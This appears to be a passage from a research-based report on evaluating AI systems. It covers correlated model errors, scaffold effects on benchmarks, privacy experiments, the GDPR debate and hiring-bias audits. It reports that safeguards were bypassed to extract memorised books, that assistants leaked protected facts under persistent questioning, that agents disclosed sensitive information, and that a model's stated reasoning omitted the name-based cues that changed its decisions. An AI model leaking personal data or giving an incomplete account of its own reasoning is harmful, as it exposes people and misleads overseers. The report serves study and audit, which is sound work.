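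Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. A well-written wrong option attracts people too, so random choice is a low baseline. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Only a marginal pattern remained after Ali corrected for this. The result shows that an effect of test format can look like a shared gap in knowledge. It does not refute Kim and colleagues, because Ali did not measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer.

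Forecasting avoids the problem of answer letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect correlation. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. However, the human figures come from earlier research, and some events surprise everyone, so part of the difference may come from the choice of questions.

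Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm ranks the same applicants and interviews its top quarter. If all firms used the same model, 75% of applicants would never get an interview, however many firms there were. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got no interview. Using a variety of models therefore helped a great deal, though much less than independent judgement would. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, so the 20% does not measure unfair rejection.

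Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

### The same model in different systems

Developers usually publish a benchmark score under the name of a model, but robustness may also depend on the model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools, runs it step by step and controls when it stops. Evaluators can test this by keeping the model the same and changing the scaffold.

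Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists scores of 33% and 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with two different scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a scientific programming benchmark. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the same model scored 78% with a third scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code. Correcting the grading by hand raised this score to 95.5%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a smaller difference on a software benchmark, where Opus 4.5 scored 46% with a standard scaffold and 55% with Claude Code.

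A specialised scaffold does not always help. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, compared specialised scaffolds with its own default ones in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 outperformed the defaults. The effect of a specialised scaffold therefore varies with the task and with the quality of the scaffold it is compared with.

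*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyzes a whole leaderboard for software tasks. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 15.6 percentage points. The median gap between models with the same scaffold was 12 points. Teams chose their own combinations of model and scaffold, so this is not a controlled experiment. A joint analysis found that models influenced scores somewhat more than scaffolds did. Repeat submissions of the same combination differed by a median of 5.4 points.

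*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which only the scaffold changed. GPT-4o's success rate on customer-service tasks varied by up to 27 percentage points. The test had 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two of them.

The order of models is often more stable than their scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), rankings stayed very similar under a new scaffold (a rank correlation above 0.90) even where scores were hard to predict. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the agreement between scaffolds varied much more from one benchmark to another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with wide margins of error. Even a stable ranking is little help in predicting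 the error rate, as the jump from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench Hard shows.

A score sometimes reflects the work of more than one model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one test of long assignments, Claude Fable 5's safety filters stopped it on about 35% of the tasks and handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluators therefore scored the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from those in which Opus 4.8 took part.

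The model still matters, since no scaffold can supply every skill that a weak model lacks. But Article 15 applies to systems, and an assessor cannot tell from a model's benchmark score how a hiring tool will perform with its own instructions, documents and access rights. The assessor needs results from the tool itself, run with the scaffold, settings and any fallback model that the employer will use.

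## Experiments on what models reveal about people

Researchers use separate experiments to study how much a model reveals about people, because tests of accuracy and robustness do not measure this. The experiments cover four ways people can lose their privacy, each with its own remedies.

| Route | Example | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A chatbot repeats a home address from its training data | How often a model reproduces text from its training |
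| Membership | An insurer finds out that a man's record was in the training data of a cancer model | How well a test tells training texts from other texts |
| Inference | A model works out who wrote an anonymous post | How often the model's conclusions about people are right |
| Disclosure out of context | An assistant that can read an employee's emails mentions her illness to a client | How often information reaches someone who should not have it |

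### How researchers measure memorisation

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for memorisation. The tester takes 100 tokens (word pieces) of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, and an exact match of that length is extremely unlikely unless the model has memorised the passage.

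Many tests make the model choose the most likely token at every step, so it always gives the same answer. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. If a model produces a passage with probability q on each independent attempt, the probability of producing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, as in the earlier example of repeated attacks. A test with a single attempt would probably miss that passage.

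A model can also match a training text by guessing well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compared training texts with similar texts that the model could not have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When 10 tokens were missing, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. With 50 missing tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorisation.

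A model can also memorise text that no one could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the older book. Only 12.3% of it was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, and this smaller figure matters more to someone worried about a leaked address. The least likely memorised passages they could detect in any of the books would take several times the age of the universe to produce, even at a thousand attempts a second.

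### Extraction from deployed models

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises early research that recovered hundreds of exact training passages from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive. Later studies found that extraction increases with model size and with the number of times a text appears in the training data. Researchers also extracted training text from commercial chatbots, despite safety training meant to prevent it.

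In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to bypass safeguards | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
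| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The table is not a ranking, because the settings differed between models and these are the best runs. Most attempts on other books recovered no more than 10%. All four models are now old. The experiment shows that safeguards in a finished product may fail to stop the model from revealing what it has memorised. It is weaker evidence about personal data, because a private address may appear on the web only once, while a famous novel appears in many copies.

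### Email addresses and phone numbers

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether the Pythia models reproduce personal data from their public training data. They checked 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) in that data by hand, then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced about 20% of the email addresses but about 4% of the phone numbers.

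An outsider rarely has the text that came before an email address in the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore used prompts that contained no personal information. From 5,000 such prompts, the model GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in its training data, which include the emails of the energy company Enron. The researchers checked every address against the data because models readily produce fake addresses that look real.

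Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, are more sceptical. They tested three models in 32 languages, and the largest model reproduced only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. It succeeded mostly when the prompt contained strong clues to the answer. For instance, the text before a phone number might contain a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When Luo and colleagues left out prompts that overlapped heavily with the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero.

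This is a serious objection to Subramani and colleagues' figures, since a model that reads "Anna Schmidt" and a company name can often guess the address. But leaving out those prompts may also remove real cases of memorisation, because most people's addresses contain their names. The Enron result is harder to dismiss, although a few of the 374 addresses could be correct guesses based on common names. A comparison with similar addresses from outside the training data, like the one Cooper and colleagues made for Wikipedia, would show how many were guessed.

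All three studies used small models, none of them recent. They provide evidence that models memorise some contact details, but they do not give a rate that a regulator could apply to a current chatbot.

### Whether a person's data was in the training set

Membership tests rely on a fainter signal, the slight improvement in how well a model usually predicts a text if it trained on that text. In the strongest tests, researchers train many "reference" models, some with the text and some without it, to estimate how well the model would have predicted the text without that training.

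This takes so much computation that earlier studies of large language models used weaker tests. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and a billion parameters. They measured success as the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

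Under typical training conditions, the highest score among the models they attacked was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The billion-parameter model scored only 0.553. Repetition raised the score of a small model from 0.620 to 0.744 when it was trained on half the data twice instead of all the data once.

Some earlier studies had reported scores of about 0.8, but many of them compared old training texts with newer texts. A test can score well on that comparison by using clues to a text's date, even if it cannot detect whether the text was in the training data.

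The weak average result is reassuring for most people whose posts end up in a huge web collection, but less so for a hospital that trains a model repeatedly on a few thousand records, where membership alone could reveal a diagnosis. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text's membership and how easily they could extract the text, so a provider that passes one test still needs the other.

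### Facts that people never disclosed

A model can also harm privacy without having memorised anything about a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from their pseudonymous posts. For 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, they removed the links and other direct identifiers and gave an agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent identified 226 people correctly (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

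Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their real profile are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. They therefore also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. Of 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine, and it misidentified two others. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

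In a larger experiment, researchers matched forum accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of the matches were correct, the language models found 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older method. Linking accounts from different film communities on Reddit was much harder, and the models found 2.8% of the users.

These experiments assumed that every author was somewhere in the set of candidates. If an attacker searched for 1,000 authors who were all in the set, at 45% recall and 99% precision, they would get about 450 right and five wrong. If only 100 of the authors were in the set and the number of wrong guesses stayed the same, the attacker would get about 45 right and five wrong, and so would accuse the wrong person one time in ten.

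It is harder to tell what a model has stored about a named individual. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested GPT-4o with 303 EU residents. For 11 of 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages, the model's answers were at least 60% accurate. But a name often suggests a person's gender and language, and for some attributes a model could score well by always giving the most common answer. If 90% of participants were heterosexual, for example, a model that always answered "heterosexual" would be 90% accurate. The study therefore measures what GPT-4o would tell a user more reliably than what it has stored about a person.

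The same problem arises with finished products. Sherman (2026) describes a test in which the technology publication Futurism asked the chatbot Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them. The harm is obvious, but the addresses could have come from several places, including old personal websites and public social media pages. A provider would have to identify the source before choosing a remedy.

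### Assistants that pass on what they were given

Agents need access to emails, files and calendars to be useful, and much of that information is suitable for some recipients but not others. Researchers usually judge whether an agent should disclose something by "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is a flow of information that follows the norms of its setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the relevant features as the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions under which it is passed on. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), a patient may expect medical data to go to a doctor, but not to a bank's loan officer.

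*CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on workplace tasks that involved both information the recipient needed and sensitive information the agent should withhold. Violation rates ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3. Agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, so a low leakage rate may partly reflect an unhelpful agent. GPT-5.2 generated the test cases and graded the results, so its mistakes about workplace norms could have affected the figures.

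Persistent questioning makes leaks more likely. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), when an assistant was allowed to share a fact only in some contexts, an automated questioner got it to leak the fact in up to 75% of cases. Often each answer looked harmless and only the combination revealed the fact, so a filter that checked one message at a time could miss the leak.

These rates depend heavily on what testers count as a leak. AgentDAM, an earlier benchmark, puts sensitive data in the task and counts any use of it as a leak, whoever receives it. *PrivacyFlow* criticises this, and also notes that existing tests cover single tasks, whereas a real assistant accumulates information over many. Newer models can still leak information, as an example in *AgentCIScope* (2026) shows, though one example does not establish a rate. When a personnel manager asked GPT-6 Astra to write to a job candidate, drawing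 on emails and documents, it disclosed information inappropriately.

### What defences achieve

The most direct defence against memorisation is to remove personal data before training, as Subramani and colleagues recommend, but this data is difficult to identify accurately. Their software found about 1.3 million apparent phone numbers in the Pythia training data, of which only about 280,000 were probably real. One false match was 2147483647, a number that programmers often use and that begins with a Dallas area code. Deleting every match would therefore remove a lot of harmless text. The team did not measure how many real numbers the software missed.

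Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change an output, a guarantee that filtering cannot offer. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) is a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models. Some developers apply differential privacy only when they adapt an existing model to new data. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the original training data remain exposed.

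The guarantee makes the model less useful. When Google released VaultGemma, it said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The noise that hides a rare address can also hide a rare fact that a user wants to know, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines this conflict. VaultGemma is far smaller than the leading commercial models, so it does not show that a company could train a model of their size with the same guarantee at an acceptable cost.

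Even a perfectly private model could identify an author from posts it reads on the web, or forward a medical report from someone's inbox. The deployer has to address these risks by limiting what the system can search, open and send, since it cannot disclose a file it has no permission to read.

### Whether a model itself contains personal data

The extraction experiments bear on a legal dispute about when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a model itself. If the GDPR applies, people may be able to require a company to correct or erase what the model holds about them. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR still covers its training and any personal data that users enter, but not the stored parameters.

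The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that training stores only statistical relationships between such fragments. In the authority's view, these lack the targeted link to a person that the EU's Court of Justice has required in its decisions on personal data. The authority also doubted that extraction attacks change this, because a match may be a coincidence, checking it requires the training data, and an attack may take disproportionate effort or break the law.

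Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Two probabilities must both be insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
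- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not

The assessor has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to supply personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never count as anonymous.

The Hamburg authority's technical argument is weak, because the way a system encodes information does not determine whether someone can recover it. A text file also consists of characters that mean nothing individually. The authority's point about coincidence was good in 2024, but researchers can now estimate how many matches are coincidental by comparing results with those for unseen text. Extraction can also be cheap. Ahmed and colleagues recovered three quarters of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro for $2.44 without bypassing any safeguards. However, Luo and colleagues'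 results partly support the authority on contact details, and a model trained like VaultGemma might pass the EDPB's test.

To decide a particular case, a regulator would need an experiment on that model using ordinary people's personal data rather than novels. The prompts should not give away the answers, and the testers should include similar data from outside the training set and record the cost of each confirmed extraction. If they could repeatedly extract real addresses at a modest cost, the model would fail the EDPB's test.

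A negative result would be harder to interpret. If 3,000 realistic conversations produced no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A service with a million conversations a day could then have up to 1,000 leaks daily. To show that the probability is insignificant, a provider would need very large tests or a mathematical guarantee.

Whether parameters "relate" to a person is a purely legal question that no experiment can settle. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) proposes treating any fact about an identifiable person as personal data if someone can recover it from the model by reasonably likely means. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model that has memorised identifiable data is itself personal data.

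Later developments in Germany have mostly gone against the Hamburg position. In July 2025 the federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim, and opened a consultation on this. Pesch (2025) reports second-hand, citing two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority expressly abandoned its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. A German court also ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a work memorised in a model can be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. The case concerned copyright, but the court accepted that a model's parameters can contain a work, which is close to what the Hamburg authority denied for personal data.

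## Audits of discriminatory outputs

Discrimination, unlike a leaked address, is rarely visible in a single reply. An applicant rejected by a hiring system cannot tell whether the same CV would have succeeded under another name. A paired-input audit can test this by changing only a sign of group membership, such as the name, and comparing the outputs. Most published audits concern hiring, where economists had long used the same method to test human employers.

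### How a paired-input audit works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, closely followed a large field experiment on American employers and replaced the employers with 14 language models. Their audit had five steps:

1. They collected 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US.
2. For each job they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.
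3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one profile at a time, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. They calculated the share of "yes" answers for each group and subtracted one from the other.
5. They checked whether chance could explain the gap, using only the pairs in which the two profiles got different answers.

GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, gave different answers for the two names in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The white name got the interview in 953 of these pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 510, or 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. If race made no difference, each group would get the interview in about 698 of the differing pairs, give or take a few dozen, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

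The gap between groups can hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but many of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Some of the differences may have come from the particular names rather than race, which an auditor could check by comparing two names from the same group.

Auditors also use the selection-rate ratio, which is the lower of two groups' selection rates divided by the higher. If a system selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.45 divided by 0.60, or 0.75. Under the US four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb for employment tests, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. This system therefore needs a closer look, but the ratio alone does not prove discrimination. Selecting 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from the other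 also gives 0.75, and chance could easily produce that difference.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Gao and colleagues describe a 2004 field experiment in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often, a ratio of 0.67. The gap was only 3.2 percentage points because few applicants got a call. If employers had called back 60% of the applicants with white-sounding names, the same gap would have given a ratio of 0.95, which passes the guideline. An audit should therefore report both the ratio and the gap.

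### What counts as discrimination in EU law

An unequal result can be any of three things, and only two of them are legal categories:

- **Statistical bias** is a systematic difference between a system's outputs and the true values, or between its outputs for two groups. It may or may not be unlawful.
- **Direct discrimination** means treating someone less favourably than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation, because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. Nobody has to intend it, and the law allows few exceptions.
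- **Indirect discrimination** means that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

A paired-input audit suits direct discrimination well because the two candidates are comparable by design. The evidence is still imperfect. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name can also suggest education, income or citizenship, so a model may be reacting to apparent class. A preference for a minority group can also be direct discrimination, since EU law permits positive action only within limits.

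The usual audit, which compares a model's outputs for inputs that differ only in a protected characteristic such as gender, cannot detect indirect discrimination. Suppose a model marks down every CV with a career break. This would hurt women more if they take more parental leave, but the male and female versions of each CV contain the same break, so the audit would find no gap. An auditor needs data on real applicants to find the disadvantage.

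*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, uses data on 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from one vendor, Pymetrics. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants were for positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group by US legal standards. Pymetrics scores applicants on online games instead of CVs. According to Fortune (2026), the company's own analysis had found no disparities large enough to raise legal concerns.

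The two analyses differ because Pymetrics pooled all its applicants, whereas Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and 45 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants for another. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.75 for each job, but the pooled rates are identical. The Pymetrics algorithms are not general-purpose models, so the percentages do not apply to chatbots, but pooling could hide disparities in any hiring tool.

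### From one direction of bias to several

Early audits mostly found the bias that people expected. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank CVs by their similarity to a job advertisement. According to a summary by the recruitment company Pin, white-associated names ranked higher in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Keita and colleagues report that female-associated names ranked higher in only 11.1%. The same year, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues varied dialect instead of names and found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African-American English.

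Results for newer models and other tasks are mixed. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had several language models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs. They report in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, even when qualifications were identical.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models favoured Black and female candidates once the hiring task became more realistic. They changed the names on real CVs and instructed the models not to discriminate. With a short, simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When they added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates.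 The largest gap in any condition was 12 points.

The gap remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, so those phrases do not seem to explain it. An employer who read the models' written reasoning would also miss the bias. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, however, so even this test was simpler than real recruitment.

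Gao and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in a simpler test. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Ten of the 12 newer models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal between model generations, but their only older model was GPT-3.5, from 2023.

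By contrast, Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men in estimated salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. The male versions received higher average estimates in every combination of model and assigned role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The male and female versions differed in descriptive words as well as names, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for example. In a follow-up with identical descriptions, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

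The bias can also depend on the job. In research published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, and models then screened them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gender gap in screening was near zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same pattern with Mexican CVs. Women applying to drive trucks scored higher when presented as men, and men applying to be nurses scored higher when presented as women. An employer that hires only truck drivers would learn little from the average across occupations.

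### Women who are younger on paper

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) examined a statistical bias that can be checked against official data. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, but women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos.

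The team then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using male and female names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women on these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the model graded the CVs, it scored older applicants higher, and older men highest, but it scored young women higher than young men.

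The model generated different careers for men and women before grading them, so this is not a paired-input audit. The design captures a harm that a test with identical CVs would miss, which is that an applicant who asks a chatbot for help may get a weaker CV because of her name. The tests date from June 2024 and cover one model, so the size of the effect may be different now.

### Why audits disagree

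The model's version explains only part of the variation between audits. GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' interviews and in Keita and colleagues' salaries, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that the JobFair audit found it biased against men in all three industries tested. The name "GPT-3.5" covers several releases, but the audits also used different tasks. Keita and colleagues found that results varied by task even for the same candidates. Their models gave men higher salaries, but the job recommendations for men leaned only slightly towards management.

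Small changes to the prompt can also create or remove a gap. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. In Keita and colleagues' follow-up, a male name and title raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert.

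When a model compares two CVs side by side, their order can matter as much as the candidates' gender or race. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which order effects were comparable to demographic effects. An auditor should therefore show the model every pair in both orders. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) studied the effects of gender and order, and found that nearly all of the 22 models tested preferred women across 70 professions.

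The choice of groups also affects the result. If a model gave Black women two points more than comparable white women and Black men two points less than comparable white men, an audit of race alone would find no difference. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one Gemini model gave an unqualified candidate a lower score when the CV had a name, whether male or female. A nameless CV is a useful control because a comparison between men and women would miss this effect.

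An audit result therefore applies only to the model, prompt, task and groups in that audit. An employer cannot use the average of the published gaps to estimate the gap in its own tool.

### Bias benchmarks in developers' reports

Developers usually report a question-and-answer benchmark instead of an audit. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), from 2021, describes two people and asks which one fits a stereotype. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The passage does not include this information, so the correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember people's names, so the correct answer is the 22-year-old.

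Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, gives these scores for four models:

| Model | Correct when the text lacks the answer | Correct when the text gives the answer | Bias score without the answer | Bias score with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | −0.91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02% | −2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55% | 1.77% |
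| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | −1.84% |

The bias score is positive if a model's errors lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away from them. When the text lacks the answer, a model that makes almost no errors must have a bias score close to zero. A model could also get 100% on these questions by always answering "unknown", but it would then fail the questions whose answer is in the text. Opus 5 got nearly one in five of those wrong. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

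These scores are good evidence that the models rarely state a stereotype as fact when a question invites them to, but weak evidence that they would be fair in hiring. A model that screens applicants has to choose among them and usually cannot answer "unknown". Keita and colleagues cite research in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced in advice on salary negotiations, and other research in which models that passed explicit tests still showed stereotypes when comparing two candidates. Karvonen and Marks's results fit this pattern, with gaps near zero in their simple test but not in their realistic one.

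BBQ scores may still have predictive value. A direct test would measure BBQ scores and audit gaps for the same current models and check whether the two correlate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not provide such a test, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to emerging risks and left out bias, which the 2025 edition had covered.

### Sources of bias and attempts to remove it

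Unequal outputs can come from the training text, human feedback, a deployer's instructions or the way people use the system. In human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers like the highly rated ones. Researchers have isolated some of these four sources much better than others.

| Source | Evidence | Isolated by experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Nine language models associate women with youth, as online images do | No, Guilbeault and colleagues did not train models on altered text |
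| Human feedback | Newer models lean the opposite way from GPT-3.5 | No, Gao and colleagues offer changes in later training as a hypothesis |
| Instructions | Gaps appear when Karvonen and Marks add company details to the same CVs | Yes |
| Use | Models form new stereotypes from feedback on their decisions | Yes, in a simulated hiring game |

The training text is a plausible source of discriminatory outputs, and Patro and colleagues also attribute stereotypes in machine translation to it. To isolate the effect of the text or of human feedback, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in that respect, which is expensive for large models. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap and Llama 3.3 70B had no clear gap, but the two models differ in size and release date as well as in training.

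Bias can arise in use even if the groups being judged are equal. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game in which researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago invented four ethnic groups whose members were equally likely to succeed in every job. The player assigns candidates to jobs and learns whether each hire worked out. If the first doctor hired from one group, the Tufa, fails by bad luck, a player who never hires another Tufa doctor never gets the evidence that Tufa candidates are as likely to succeed in that job as anyone else. Language models developed such biases more readily than people did. A hiring system that learns from its own past decisions could develop bias in the same way.

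Bias can also accumulate when models do several steps in a row. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that gender bias built up from CV writing to screening in the research in the *Proceedings*.

Karvonen and Marks tested the simplest remedy, telling the model not to discriminate, with four instructions that ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. All four worked well in the simple setting, but large gaps remained in the realistic one. Removing names is not enough either. In the *Proceedings* research, a classifier could still identify the intended gender of 81% of the CVs after direct references to gender had been removed. Karvonen and Marks found that membership of a college's alumni network was enough to produce a racial gap in CVs without names.

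Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal calculations. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find the direction that separates the two groups. While the model read a CV, they moved its activations along this direction to the midpoint between the two averages. For example, if texts about one group average 1 along this direction and texts about the other average 3, they set every CV to 2. They did the same for gender.

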